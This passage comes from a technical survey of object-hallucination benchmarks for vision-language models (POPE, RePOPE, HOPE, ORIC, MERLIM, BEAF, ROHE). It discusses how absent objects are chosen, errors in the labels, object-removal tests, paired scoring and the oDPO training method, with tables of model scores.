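The popular version would use questions about a person, a chair and a car. According to Xie, Xiao and colleagues (2025) in *What Makes "Good" Distractors for Object Hallucination Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models?*, the adversarial version goes through the present objects one at a time. For the monitor, it selects the keyboard. It would select the keyboard for the mouse too, but the keyboard is already on the list, so it selects the chair. For the cup, it selects the person.

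Two of the three adversarial objects are therefore also on the popular list. Only the keyboard's frequency depends strongly on what else is in the picture. Keyboards are 3.2 times as common in photographs with a monitor as they are overall, while people are only 1.1 times as common in photographs with a cup. The rule favours objects that are common everywhere because it ranks objects by the number of shared photographs.

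### How the models of 2023 answered

POPE's main score is F1, which combines precision and recall as 2PR / (P + R). A model that always answers yes has 50% precision and 100% recall, so its F1 is 66.7%. The false-yes rates in this table follow from the recall and the share of yes answers that Li, Du and colleagues report.

| Model | F1, random | F1, popular | F1, adversarial | False-yes rate, random | False-yes rate, popular | False-yes rate, adversarial |
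|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 89.3% | 83.5% | 78.5% | 16% | 31% | 45% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 78.9% | 72.2% | 71.4% | 27% | 46% | 50% |
| LLaVA | 68.7% | 67.7% | 67.0% | 91% | 95% | 98% |
| mPLUG-Owl | 68.1% | 66.8% | 66.8% | 93% | 98% | 98% |
| MultiModal-GPT | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last three models answered yes to at least 95% of all questions, so the choice of absent object could make little difference to their answers.

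The results for InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 are more informative. Li, Du and colleagues considered the decline from the random version to the adversarial one consistent with both of their hypotheses. For MiniGPT-4, however, most of the change came from frequency. Its false-yes rate rose by 19 points from the random version to the popular one, and by only 4 more in the adversarial version. InstructBLIP's rate rose by 15 points and then by another 13, so co-occurrence may have mattered more for that model.

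To show that POPE is stable, the researchers asked LLaVA the questions in four different wordings, and its F1 stayed between 66.7% and 68.7%. This is weak evidence, because a model that answers yes to nearly everything will get about the same score however the question is phrased. A comparison with captions is better evidence that the answers mean something. InstructBLIP answered no for 1,303 objects, and none of them appeared in its captions. MiniGPT-4 answered no for 1,445, and 5 of them appeared in its captions.

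### Errors in the labels

POPE takes its correct answers from COCO's labels. For *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people check all 500 images and agree on whether each object was present, absent or ambiguous.

| Questions | Label wrong | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| Answer yes (same in all versions) | 9.3% | 13.8% |
| Answer no, random | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| Answer no, popular | 2.6% | 4.4% |
| Answer no, adversarial | 2.2% | 7.3% |

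Most of the wrong "yes" labels involve a similar or related object. For example, COCO's annotators labelled a scooter as a motorcycle, and a mouse and keyboard as a laptop. The wrong "no" labels mostly involve things that are easy to overlook, such as people behind glass or a strip of carrot in coleslaw. One ambiguous case is whether a teddy bear counts as a bear.

The adversarial version has more doubtful "no" labels than the random one, probably because an object that suits the scene is more likely to be in the image unnoticed. About 33 of its 1,500 "no" labels are wrong and another 110 are ambiguous. PaliGemma2-3B, one of the more cautious models, gave only 64 false "yes" answers in this version according to the original labels, and some of those may have been correct.

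Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong labels, dropped the ambiguous questions and rescored 17 models. This table shows some of the largest changes in average F1 across the three versions.

| Model | Rank and F1 on POPE | Rank and F1 on RePOPE | Share of yes answers on POPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 1st, 90.1% | 10th, 91.3% | 54.0% |
| Ovis2-4B | 3rd, 89.9% | 1st, 94.2% | 46.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Llama | 7th, 89.3% | 16th, 89.8% | 52.2% |
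| InternVL2.5-78B | 12th, 88.7% | 2nd, 94.1% | 43.7% |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 14th, 87.4% | 4th, 92.9% | 41.2% |

The models that rose under the new labels had answered yes less often. The old labels counted the scooter as a motorcycle, so a model that correctly answered no was marked wrong, while the new labels count a yes as a hallucination. In the random version, the number of false yes answers nearly doubled for most models, from 60 to 111 for InternVL2.5-26B. The original labels had therefore hidden many errors that probably come from one object resembling another.

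Correcting the labels did not make the test much harder. Many models still answered over 90% of both kinds of question correctly. Neuhaus and Hein suggest also using harder tests, such as one based on *DASH* (2025). This method searches for real photographs in which a model reports an object that a detector does not find.

### Searching for more misleading objects

Xie and colleagues argue that POPE has become outdated because it uses category statistics to choose absent objects, regardless of what a particular image looks like. Their benchmark, HOPE, compares three rules for choosing absent objects. They used 2,000 images from Objects365, a dataset with 365 types of object, and picked six present and six absent objects per image under each rule.

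The first rule follows POPE and scores an absent object d by Count(p, d) / Count(p), the share of images with a present object p that also contain d. The second picks absent objects whose names CLIP places close to the name of a present object, as a rough measure of visual similarity. The third picks the absent objects that CLIP matches most closely to the image itself. This table shows the precision of three of the six tested models.

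| Model | Co-occurrence | Similarity | Match to the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT 8B | 81.9% | 76.5% | 71.5% |
| InternVL3 8B | 83.7% | 80.1% | 77.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 86.8% | 85.3% | 81.4% |

The questions about present objects were the same throughout, so recall did not change. The drop in precision from the first rule to the third means that Qwen2.5-VL gave about 50% more false yes answers, and LLaVA-NeXT about 80% more.

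Co-occurrence was therefore the least effective of the three rules at causing errors. However, some of the extra errors may be correct answers, because an object that CLIP matches closely to an image may be in the image even if the labellers missed it.

Two larger drops are weaker evidence about absent objects. When Xie and colleagues combined the three rules, LLaVA-NeXT's precision fell to 54.5%. The combined test seems to include about three times as many absent objects for the same number of present ones, which lowers precision even if the false-yes rate stays the same. Their headline result, a drop of 9 to 24 points compared with POPE, comes from questions that misdescribe an object that is present, such as by giving it the wrong colour.

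In *ORIC*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2025) also asked about objects whose presence or absence conflicts with what the scene suggests. They took 50 POPE questions and changed the object in each, keeping the image and the correct answer. For a baseball field, they asked about a vehicle in the picture instead of a bat. For a field with a cow, they asked about an absent sheep instead of an absent truck. GPT-5 had answered all 50 original questions correctly, but its macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for yes and for no, fell to 60.8% on the new ones. The scores of three open models fell from at least 96% to about 58%.

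Li, Ling and colleagues attribute this drop purely to the conflict between object and context, because the images are the same. But the objects differ, and some are harder to recognise than others. For example, a model that reports a sheep may have mistaken the cow for one.

ORIC produces such questions automatically, using different methods for present and absent objects. For present objects, it splits the objects in the image into a larger and a smaller half by area. GPT-5 receives only the names of the larger objects and classifies each smaller object as expected or unexpected alongside them. The questions are about the unexpected ones.

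ORIC chooses which absent objects to ask about by using CLIP to find the most similar other photograph. It then picks the objects absent from the first photograph that CLIP matches most closely to the second. If the first photograph shows a desk without a keyboard, the second might show a desk with one, so the keyboard would score highly.

The benchmark has 1,000 COCO images and 2,000 questions, half of which have the answer yes. Li, Ling and colleagues tested 18 vision-language models on it and averaged the results over four question wordings.

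| Model | Macro F1 on POPE | Macro F1 on ORIC | Misses on ORIC | False-yes rate on ORIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88.6% | 78.6% | 29.1% | 11.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 88.0% | 79.6% | 25.5% | 15.3% |
| InternVL3-9B | 88.7% | 76.9% | 28.5% | 17.7% |
| LLaVA-1.6-13B | 88.1% | 74.4% | 18.5% | 32.4% |

The three strongest models missed unexpected objects more often than they reported absent ones. Object size is only part of the reason. In ORIC, 45% of the present objects are small, compared with 28% in POPE, but even among objects of similar size, GPT-5's recall was 10 to 17 points lower on ORIC than on POPE.

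In a separate comparison, false-yes rates were much higher for ORIC's absent objects than for random ones. GPT-5's rate rose from 4% to 16%, and Qwen3-VL-8B's rose from 3% to 16%. The largest rise in percentage points, from 14.5% to 47%, was for Grounding DINO 1.5 Pro, an object detector that marks objects it is told to find. As with the COCO classifier, a language model's expectations cannot be the only cause.

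The researchers also checked 300 of their questions by hand and found six errors, some in the labels and some in the supposed conflict with the scene. This suggests that wrong labels explain little of the increase in false "yes" answers.

### Where models stand on POPE

Open models from 2025 score near the top of POPE's scale. *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Walter and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracies of 97% for Qwen3-VL-8B, 98% for InternVL3-8B and 94% for Gemma 3 12B. Without an image, accuracy fell to between 50% and 57%, so the wording of the questions alone is little help in answering them.

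POPE scores from different papers are hard to compare. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 97% in tests by Lan and colleagues but only 88% in tests by Li, Ling and colleagues. Accuracy and macro F1 are usually close on a balanced test, so the choice of measure can't explain a gap that large. Differences in the questions, their wording or the scoring program might explain it.

*Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (Jayakumar and Thilak, 2026) found that the scoring program alone can change LLaVA-1.5-7B's score by several points. Some programs decide between yes and no by comparing the probabilities of two vocabulary entries, but the model has separate entries for "yes" and "Yes", with and without a space before them. LLaVA-1.5-7B always answered with a capitalised word after a space. A program that compared the lower-case entries without a space counted 56% of its no answers in POPE's adversarial version as yes.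 This error lowered F1 from 82.2% to 76.1% and raised the share of yes answers from 45% to 76%, which made the model look biased towards yes when it was not.

Jayakumar and Thilak surveyed six papers on reducing hallucination in this model. None describes how the model's answers were read, so readers can't check whether they were read correctly. Five of the six report improvements on the adversarial version that are smaller than this 6.1-point difference.

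When its answers were read correctly, LLaVA-1.5-7B wrongly said yes to 3%, 7% and 12% of the questions about absent objects in the random, popular and adversarial versions. The first LLaVA's rates rose in the same order but were all above 90%.

### Limits of changing only the question

A model can correctly answer yes without recognising the object. The program described earlier looks only for monitors, but it would correctly answer yes to a question about a keyboard whenever the image contained both.

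Lan and colleagues tested how much models' correct answers depend on the object being visible. They took POPE questions whose correct answer was yes and blacked out either the object's pixels or the whole rectangle around it. This table shows how often models still answered yes.

| Model | Original image | Object blacked out | Rectangle blacked out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99% | 94% | 84% |
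| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96% | 90% | 74% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 96% | 83% | 59% |
| InternVL3-8B | 97% | 80% | 57% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93% | 75% | 44% |

Lan and colleagues conclude that the surrounding scene may be enough to keep a model answering yes after the object is removed. The first mask is weak evidence for this because it leaves the object's silhouette, and a keyboard-shaped black patch below a monitor probably is a keyboard. The rectangular mask hides the outline, but a person might still guess what was behind it. When the researchers instead had an image generator replace the object with something unrelated, six models still answered yes in 27% to 63% of cases. Those answers are harder to justify, provided that the generator replaced every instance of the object.

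Questions about absent objects have a different problem. *When Prompts Override Vision* (2026) describes a benchmark that treats a false yes about a likely object, such as a chair in a picture of a table, as a sign that the model relies on co-occurrence. Other explanations fit the same answer. Suppose a model often reports keyboards in photographs of desks without one, but never reports bears in them. Keyboards do appear with monitors more often than bears do, but the two objects also differ in other ways:

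- Keyboards may be more common in the training data overall, so the model may report them more readily in any picture.
- A bear would fill much of the photograph, so the model can rule it out easily. A keyboard could be small or half hidden under papers.
- Desks contain things that resemble keyboards, such as laptops and calculators, but nothing that resembles a bear.
- The label is more likely to be wrong for the keyboard, because the people who labelled the image could have overlooked one.

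Resemblance can be especially hard to separate from co-occurrence as a cause of hallucination, since objects that appear together often look alike. *Hallucinatory Image Tokens* (2025) describes a model that wrongly reported a television in a picture with a microwave. The researchers traced the error mainly to the part of the image showing the microwave, whose glass panel and white frame look like a television's. Both appliances are also common in homes, so a benchmark based on co-occurrence could count this as an error caused by context.

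Asking about the same object before and after an edit avoids comparing different objects.

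## Removing the object that the question asks about

In a removal test, researchers ask a model the same polling question about a photograph that contains the target object and about a copy from which they have erased it. The correct answer changes from yes to no. The wording of the question, the type of object and most of the photograph stay the same, so they can't explain a difference between the two answers.

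In the desk example, a model that says yes only when it detects the keyboard should answer yes before the keyboard is removed and no afterward. If a model answers yes both times, POPE would still count its first answer as correct, but the second answer shows that the model would have said yes even without the keyboard.

If the model answers yes both with and without the keyboard, the rest of the picture and the question were enough to produce that answer. The keyboard may still have had a large effect on the probability of "yes". For example, that probability could be 99% with the keyboard in view and 60% without it, and the answer would be yes both times.

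### Correct answers that outlast the object

Villa, León Alcázar and colleagues (2023), in *Behind the Magic, MERLIM*, use the term "hidden" hallucination for a correct report of an object that the model repeats after the object is removed from the image. In their example, InstructBLIP listed a small tennis racquet in a cluttered photograph and still listed it after they erased it.

The researchers made 31,373 edited images from 4,183 COCO photographs, erasing one object at a time. Most of the edited images still show other objects of the same type as the erased one, so the researchers looked for hidden hallucinations using only the 5,608 in which the erased object had been the only one of its type in the photograph.

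Villa and colleagues asked 11 models to list the objects in each image, with prompts such as "Itemize the things seen in the image". A program extracted the nouns from each answer and compared them with the image's labels, allowing for synonyms. Precision, the share of listed objects that are in the image, was lower on the edited images for every model. It fell most, by 8.05 points on average, for the five models that had reached about 50% or more on the originals. Villa and colleagues conclude that hidden hallucinations affect the best models most.

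Precision is a poor measure of this, however, because it can fall even when a model responds correctly to the edit. Suppose a model lists ten objects, five of which are in the photograph, and an editor erases one of those five. If the model repeats its list, precision falls from 50% to 40%. If it correctly leaves out the erased object, four of its nine objects are correct, and precision still falls, to 44%.

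The drop also depends on the length of the list. A model that lists four objects, two of them correct, would fall from 50% to 25% if it repeated the list after one of the correct objects was erased. BLIP-2, one of the five models with the largest drops, gave the shortest lists, so comparisons between models are unreliable.

Another drawback of lists is that the words a model has already written can affect the next ones. Villa and colleagues estimated how sensitive LLaVA-1.5's output was to small changes in each part of its input. The image accounted for 28% of the total sensitivity, the question for 45% and the model's own earlier words for 29%. A model that has just written "tennis court" might add "tennis racquet" because of its own text rather than the picture. Polling questions mostly avoid this, since the answer usually starts with "yes" or "no".

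MERLIM also includes yes-or-no questions about how objects relate, such as "Does the child have a tennis racquet?" If a question could refer to several objects of the same type, the researchers replaced the noun for those objects with the name of an absent object. They chose the replacements at random for one set of questions and had ChatGPT choose plausible ones for another. Accuracy on the original and edited images differed by an average of 7.49 points in the random set and 16.15 points in the plausible set.

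Language priors help explain why the gap was smaller in the random set. Answering "Does a clock have wheels?" doesn't require a picture. Among the questions that ChatGPT 3.5 answered with yes or no without an image, it was right on 80% of the random ones but only 56% of the plausible ones.

The researchers also asked each question in a negative form, which reverses the correct answer. This table shows accuracy on the plausible set.

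| Model | Original images | Edited images | Edited images, negative question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 81.4% | 76.8% | 4.7% |
| InstructBLIP, 7B | 76.8% | 67.9% | 16.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 7B | 62.1% | 24.9% | 80.2% |
| Kosmos-2 | 46.0% | 4.4% | 94.0% |

The last two figures are so far apart that Kosmos-2 must have given the same answer to a question and its negative at least 90% of the time. Qwen-VL-Chat did so at least 72% of the time. Either these models ignore the word "not" or they favour one answer whatever the question. Qwen-VL-Chat's small drop on edited images is therefore weak evidence that it detected that the object was missing.

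### How BEAF's images were made

Moon, Nam and colleagues (2024), in *BEAF*, applied removal to polling questions. They took the 500 COCO photographs that POPE uses and made 1,727 edited copies, each with every object of one type removed. With the originals, this gives 26,118 pairs of an image and a question. The work had three stages:

1. A segmentation program outlined the objects. The researchers widened the mask and used LaMa, an inpainting program, to fill the hole. They had also tried diffusion models but found that LaMa removed objects better.
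2. People sorted the results into images that were ready to use, images that needed repair and images to discard.
3. People repaired the second group by hand, removing shadows, fragments and other clues. A leftover tail, for example, suggests that a cat was there.

Moon, Nam and colleagues, in *Supplementary Material for “BEAF”*, show errors from the first stage. Some carrots remained because the mask missed them, the outline of an arm was still visible after the person had been removed, and a motorcycle's shadow was left behind. They discarded images in which the object was too large to remove convincingly, such as one where the sofa was gone but the dog still seemed to be lying on it.

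Discarding such images makes the test fairer but also changes what it measures. Large objects are hard to erase, so BEAF may contain a higher share of small objects than ordinary photographs do. That would make models look worse, because the absence of a large object is probably easy to notice.

Moon and colleagues checked the finished images with an object detector. It failed to find 95.96% of the removed objects, though traces too faint for it to detect could remain.

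### The four outcomes

The model answers twice for each removed object, once before the edit and once after, so there are four possible outcomes. BEAF calls these True Understanding, Ignorance and two kinds of Stubbornness. This table shows the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

| | After removal: no (correct) | After removal: yes (wrong) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before removal: yes (correct) | True Understanding, 32.6% | Stubbornness (yes), 61.3% | 93.9% |
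| Before removal: no (wrong) | Stubbornness (no), 6.0% | Ignorance, 0.1% | 6.1% |
| Total | 38.6% | 61.4% | 100% |

True Understanding is the same as paired scoring, which Zhang and colleagues used for clip art in 2015. A model that always answers yes would have 100% in the Stubbornness (yes) cell, and one that always answers no would have 100% in the Stubbornness (no) cell.

Before removal, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered yes for 93.9% of the objects, which is True Understanding plus Stubbornness (yes), or 32.6% + 61.3%. It therefore missed about 6% of the objects that were present. After removal, it answered yes for 61.4%, which is Stubbornness (yes) plus Ignorance, or 61.3% + 0.1%. Of the objects it had correctly reported at first, it still reported 65% after removal (61.3 / 93.9).

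The first yes rate minus the second equals True Understanding minus Ignorance. Since Ignorance was below 1% for every model that Moon and colleagues tested, True Understanding almost equals the drop in the yes rate. The name overstates what the metric measures, because a model can score well by responding to any difference between the two pictures that makes "yes" less likely, including a blurred patch.

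Ignorance is rare because the two answers are closely linked. If they were independent, 6.1% × 61.4%, or 3.7%, of the cases would be ignorance, but only 0.1% are. When LLaVA-1.5-7B failed to detect an object that was there, it almost never reported the object after it was removed.

A separate measure, Indecision, covers questions about objects that the edit did not remove. The correct answer stays the same, so any change from right to wrong or from wrong to right counts against the model:

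Indecision = (right then wrong + wrong then right) / all pairs about other objects

For LLaVA-1.5-7B this was 5.6%, which has its own denominator and so is not part of the 100% in the table. The low figure suggests that editing alone does not often flip the model's answers. However, it is not a true sham-edit rate, since many of these edits remove an object that usually appears with the one in the question.

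The next table shows all six models, with their ordinary accuracy on the whole dataset.

| Model | True Understanding | Stubbornness (yes) | Stubbornness (no) | Indecision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shikra, 7B | 52.7% | 31.2% | 15.7% | 5.7% | 84.5% |
| InstructBLIP, 7B | 33.5% | 51.3% | 14.6% | 5.2% | 82.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 7B | 32.6% | 61.3% | 6.0% | 5.6% | 79.7% |
| mPLUG-Owl2, 7B | 24.6% | 72.1% | 3.3% | 7.0% | 69.1% |
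| LLaVA-1.5, 13B | 24.3% | 72.0% | 3.5% | 6.4% | 74.9% |
| InstructBLIP, 13B | 11.1% | 84.4% | 4.2% | 6.1% | 71.5% |

The larger version of each model did worse than the smaller one because it answered yes more often after the object was removed. Being better at general visual questions did not help either. mPLUG-Owl2 had the highest reported score on VQA v2 among the 7B models but the lowest True Understanding.

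Moon and colleagues suggest that Shikra did best because its training includes the locations of objects. That may be part of the reason, but Shikra also missed 16% of the objects in the original photographs, compared with 6% for LLaVA-1.5-7B, so some of its advantage could come from answering "no" more often in general.

### Why ordinary accuracy looks better

LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 79.7% of all BEAF questions correctly, but it was right both before and after the removal for only 32.6% of the removed objects. Part of this gap arises because the second score requires two correct answers, but most of it comes from the mix of questions. Only about 1,727 of the 26,118 questions concern an object that the researchers removed from the image, assuming one such question per edited image. The rest concern objects that are still there or were never there. The correct answer is no for 68% of all questions,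 so always answering no would give 68% accuracy.

The model's precision and recall imply that it wrongly answered yes to about 25% of all questions about absent objects. The rate was 61.4% for removed objects, so it was about 21%, or roughly a third as high, for objects that had never been in the photograph.

This is roughly what one would expect if context matters, because removing an object leaves the scene it belonged to, whereas an object from POPE's lists may have little to do with the picture. Unlike objects that were never present, removed objects could also leave traces in the image.

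BEAF's absolute rates are less certain than the comparison between them. Jayakumar and Thilak found false-yes rates of 3% to 12% for the same model on POPE, which uses the same original photographs as BEAF. Differences in the prompt or in how a program read the answers may have raised both of BEAF's rates.

Moon and colleagues also sorted the images by the number of objects in them. As scenes became more crowded, Shikra's True Understanding fell about twice as fast as its accuracy. More objects provide more context, but objects in crowded scenes are also likely to be smaller and harder to recognize.

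### How one removal changes other answers

BEAF also includes a table for examining a single photograph in detail. The table has a row for each removed object and a column for each object asked about. The first row is for the original photograph. Blue cells mark correct answers and red cells mark wrong ones.

One of these tables covers a desk scene. Its rows are the original image and six edited copies, each missing one object (the screen, laptop, keyboard, chair, mouse or phone), and its columns are 14 questions. Here is a smaller version with invented answers, for a desk with a monitor, a keyboard and a mouse but no book.

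| Removed object | Keyboard? | Mouse? | Book? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes (correct) | Yes (correct) | Yes (wrong) |
| Keyboard | Yes (wrong) | Yes (correct) | Yes (wrong) |
| Mouse | No (wrong) | No (correct) | Yes (wrong) |
| Monitor | Yes (correct) | Yes (correct) | No (correct) |

The "Keyboard?" column shows two failures. The model still reports the keyboard after it is removed, and it misses the keyboard when only the mouse is removed. The second failure suggests that the model had used the mouse as a cue to recognize the keyboard.

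The "Book?" column is the most useful for studying co-occurrence. The model reports a book that isn't in the original photograph, then stops reporting it when the monitor is removed. The edit did not remove a book, so leftover traces of one cannot explain either answer. The monitor's absence, or something about removing it, must have changed the answer.

Moon and colleagues found both patterns in Shikra's answers. In one photograph, the model correctly reported a book. It still reported the book after they removed it, and it missed the book when they removed only the couch. In another photograph, most of the model's wrong answers became correct after they removed a vase or a book.

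These are single examples, and a large edit such as removing a couch can disturb much of the picture. Indecision combines all such changes into one rate, regardless of which objects were involved or whether the model switched to yes or to no. BEAF has no overall figure for how often removing a context object stops a model from inventing something. *Causal-HalBench* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that BEAF measures whether a model perceives a change but does not investigate spurious correlations.

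Models most often gave wrong answers when the removed object was a traffic light, vase or remote control. Moon and colleagues suspect that these objects are visually complex or rare in the training data.

They also asked five models to describe an image of a street with a trolley car, before and after they removed the traffic lights from it. Three models still mentioned traffic lights after the edit. A fourth no longer mentioned them but added a stop sign, which would also fit a street scene. GPT-4 mentioned traffic lights only when describing the original image.

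### ROHE: removing objects that appear once

*Evaluating and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) introduces ROHE (Removed Object Hallucination Evaluation), which has about three times as many removals as BEAF. He, Sun and colleagues built it from COCO's 2017 validation images, partly to avoid photographs that the models had seen in training. They again used LaMa, and removed an object only if the photograph contained no others of its type. People then checked the results and kept 5,504 pairs in which they found no visual traces and could tell that the object was absent.

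The benchmark's first score is the share of original photographs for which the model correctly answers yes, and its second is the share of pairs for which the model answers correctly both times. Subtracting the second from the first gives the share of pairs for which the model answers yes both times, which BEAF would call Stubbornness (yes). This table shows the scores for some of the models.

| Model | Right on original | Right on both | Yes both times |
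|---|---|---|---|
| Monkey-Chat | 86.01% | 68.15% | 17.9% |
| Qwen-VL-Plus | 91.41% | 67.17% | 24.2% |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 95.93% | 67.13% | 28.8% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 98.46% | 58.81% | 39.7% |
| SPHINX-1k | 98.29% | 53.67% | 44.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 99.82% | 39.21% | 60.6% |
| SPHINX | 98.58% | 37.59% | 61.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 99.89% | 27.53% | 72.4% |
| InstructBLIP-13B | 99.18% | 9.25% | 89.9% |
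| GLaMM | 99.84% | 6.03% | 93.8% |

LLaVA-1.5-7B answered correctly on nearly every original photograph, but it got both images right in only 39.21% of pairs. It answered yes to both images in 60.6% of pairs, almost the same as the 61.3% on BEAF, although the photographs and manual checks were different. The 13B version was again worse than the 7B version.

Paired scoring can hide differences between models. Monkey-Chat and LLaVA-1.6-34B have almost the same paired score, but Monkey-Chat missed 14% of the objects in the original photographs and LLaVA-1.6-34B missed 4%. Monkey-Chat offset these misses by making fewer false reports after the objects were removed. Readers need all four outcomes to see which error a model tends to make.

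He and colleagues found that models that process images at higher resolution tended to do better. In the closest comparison, a version of SPHINX that used 224-by-224-pixel images scored 37.59%, and one that used 448-by-448-pixel images scored 53.67%. This suggests that part of the problem is poor perception. If a model receives too little detail to tell whether a keyboard is there, it has to rely more on the monitor and the mouse.

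GLaMM's result also casts doubt on the explanation that Shikra did well on BEAF because it was trained to locate objects. GLaMM has such training too, since it can link words to regions of an image, yet it had the lowest paired score of all. He and colleagues note that they did not give GLaMM the optional input that points to a region, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

Scores varied widely by type of object. This table shows how often two of the models answered correctly for both images.

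| Category | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.6-34B |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | 74.57% | 88.26% |
| People | 70.39% | 83.23% |
| Food | 53.39% | 75.57% |
| Vehicles | 46.84% | 74.91% |
| Furniture | 36.91% | 65.55% |
| Kitchen items | 30.26% | 64.77% |
| Electronics | 26.34% | 62.10% |
| Sports equipment | 25.51% | 47.75% |
| Outdoor objects | 22.79% | 70.59% |
| Accessories | 16.62% | 62.88% |
| Appliances | 12.50% | 43.56% |

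People are among the objects that models do best on, even though they appear in far more COCO photographs than any other type of object. This suggests that models don't simply report whatever is common. Appliances and sports equipment, which usually appear in kitchens and on playing fields, are near the bottom for both models. In one example from He and colleagues, a model still reported a sports ball after they had removed it from a tennis scene.

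Co-occurrence would predict this ranking, but the object's size and its resemblance to what remains in the scene could also produce much of it. A removed oven leaves cupboards and worktops that look somewhat like an oven, while little in a field looks like a horse. A ball may cover so few pixels that the photographs with and without it are hard to tell apart. He et al. did not compare objects of equal size, or the same object in likely and unlikely scenes.

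### Training with the object removed

He and colleagues offer a different explanation, which is that models never learn to tell when something is missing because they learn from descriptions of what is in an image and get much less practice with what is absent. To address this, the researchers adapted direct preference optimization (DPO), a training method that makes a preferred response more likely and a rejected one less likely.

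Standard DPO compares two responses to the same image. The new version, oDPO, compares the same response for two images. If a conversation is about the colour of a cat, the method removes the cat, the most frequently mentioned object, and trains the model to find the conversation more likely with the original image than with the edited one. The reward for an image v is

r(v) = β log [π(y | x, v) / π₀(y | x, v)]

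Here x is the question, y the response, π the probability of that response under the model in training, π₀ its probability before training, and β a constant. With v′ as the edited image, the quantity to minimize is

L = −log σ(r(v) − r(v′)) − γ log σ(r(v))

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). The first term rewards a difference between the images. The second, weighted by γ, keeps the response likely for the original, since the model could otherwise create a difference just by making the response even less likely for the edited image.

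Suppose β is 1 and the response starts with a probability of 50% for both images. Both rewards are zero, so the first term is 0.69. If training moves the probabilities to 60% for the original and 30% for the edited image, the rewards become 0.18 and −0.51. Their difference is 0.69, so the first term falls to 0.41.

He and colleagues trained models on 19,000 examples. For comparison, they also ran standard DPO on the same data.

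| Model and training | Right on original | Right on both | Yes both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 99.82% | 39.21% | 60.6% |
| with standard DPO | 99.89% | 38.94% | 61.0% |
| with oDPO | 98.49% | 61.65% | 36.8% |
| LLaVA-1.6-13B | 98.46% | 55.89% | 42.6% |
| with standard DPO | 98.13% | 43.95% | 54.2% |
| with oDPO | 90.75% | 63.06% | 27.7% |

For LLaVA-1.5-7B, oDPO removed about two fifths of the repeated yes answers and added few misses. The gains extended to unedited photographs, so the model did not merely learn to recognize LaMa's edits. The share of image descriptions with an invented object fell from 53.3% to 34.3%, and accuracy on AMBER, a benchmark with questions about what an image shows, rose from 71.5% to 80.2%.

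A short period of training prevented many of the false reports, so the model's design does not make them unavoidable. The results are much weaker evidence that a lack of training on absent objects caused the reports, because training can reduce errors without correcting their original cause. He and colleagues also did not measure how much the original training data had taught the models about absent objects.

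oDPO doesn't directly teach a model to say that an object is absent, either. It makes the model less likely to describe the cat when the cat has been removed, but the training data need not include the correct response, "there is no cat". In this respect, it resembles Chen and colleagues' 2020 masking procedure, which trained a model not to be confident in the answer "green" when the tie was missing.

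Training on these edited images needs a control, like the random guidance that Shrestha and colleagues tried on VQA models. Here, the control would be to remove an object that the conversation does not mention and see whether the model improves as much. A comparison with standard DPO does not test this, because standard DPO uses no edited images.

A general shift towards answering "no" could also explain some of the gain. LLaVA-1.6-13B's misses on the original photographs rose from 1.5% to 9.3% after oDPO. LLaVA-1.5-7B had far fewer misses, but it answered "yes" so often that it could shift towards "no" without missing many more objects. A paired score alone can't distinguish such a shift from a better ability to detect objects.

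The other methods that He and colleagues tried on LLaVA-1.5-7B had little effect on ROHE, even when they improved the model's descriptions. EOS, for example, cut the share of descriptions with an invented object from 53.3% to 41.7%, but the model's paired score with EOS was 38.24%, slightly lower than without it. A method can therefore reduce invented objects in descriptions without reducing false answers about a removed object.

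### Scores for newer models

Newer models have superseded those in the original BEAF and ROHE tests. *Poison as Cure* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested several 2024 models on BEAF as a baseline for a method that adds noise to images. These are the models' scores without the noise.

| Model | True Understanding | Stubbornness (yes) | Stubbornness (no) | Indecision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 67.0% | 17.9% | 14.6% | 3.0% |
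| Ovis1.6-Gemma2 | 66.3% | 19.9% | 13.5% | 2.8% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 65.8% | 21.3% | 12.8% | 2.6% |
| InternVL2 | 64.1% | 12.6% | 21.9% | 6.2% |
| Qwen2-VL | 54.8% | 33.7% | 11.2% | 4.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 34.3% | 60.7% | 4.7% | 5.4% |

LLaVA-1.5's scores are close to the original ones, so the comparison with newer models is probably fair. The newer models reported between 14% and 34% of the removed objects, compared with 61% for LLaVA-1.5. Newer versions of these models have since come out, and *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) is a more recent removal test.

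As false reports became rarer, misses mattered more. InternVL2 answered no both before and after removal for 21.9% of the objects, and yes both times for only 12.6%. Only the repeated yes is an object hallucination, so calling both kinds of answer "stubborn" hides this difference.

Some of those misses may come from wrong labels, because BEAF takes its objects from the same POPE questions in which Neuhaus and Hein found many errors. If COCO labels a scooter as a motorcycle, BEAF counts a model as stubborn for correctly saying, both before and after the scooter is removed, that there is no motorcycle. Even a perfect model might therefore score well below 100% on True Understanding.

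## How the strength of an expectation changes the result

BEAF and ROHE count every removal equally, whether the removed object was almost certain or only fairly likely to be there. If co-occurrence leads models to report absent objects, stronger expectations should produce more false reports. In the invented counts for desks, keyboards appear in 80% of the photographs with a monitor but only 20% of those with a cup. A model that relies on co-occurrence should therefore report an erased keyboard more often beside a monitor than beside a cup.

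### Scenes, pairs and parts

A removal can go against three kinds of expectation:

- A scene usually contains a typical object, such as a toothbrush in a bathroom.
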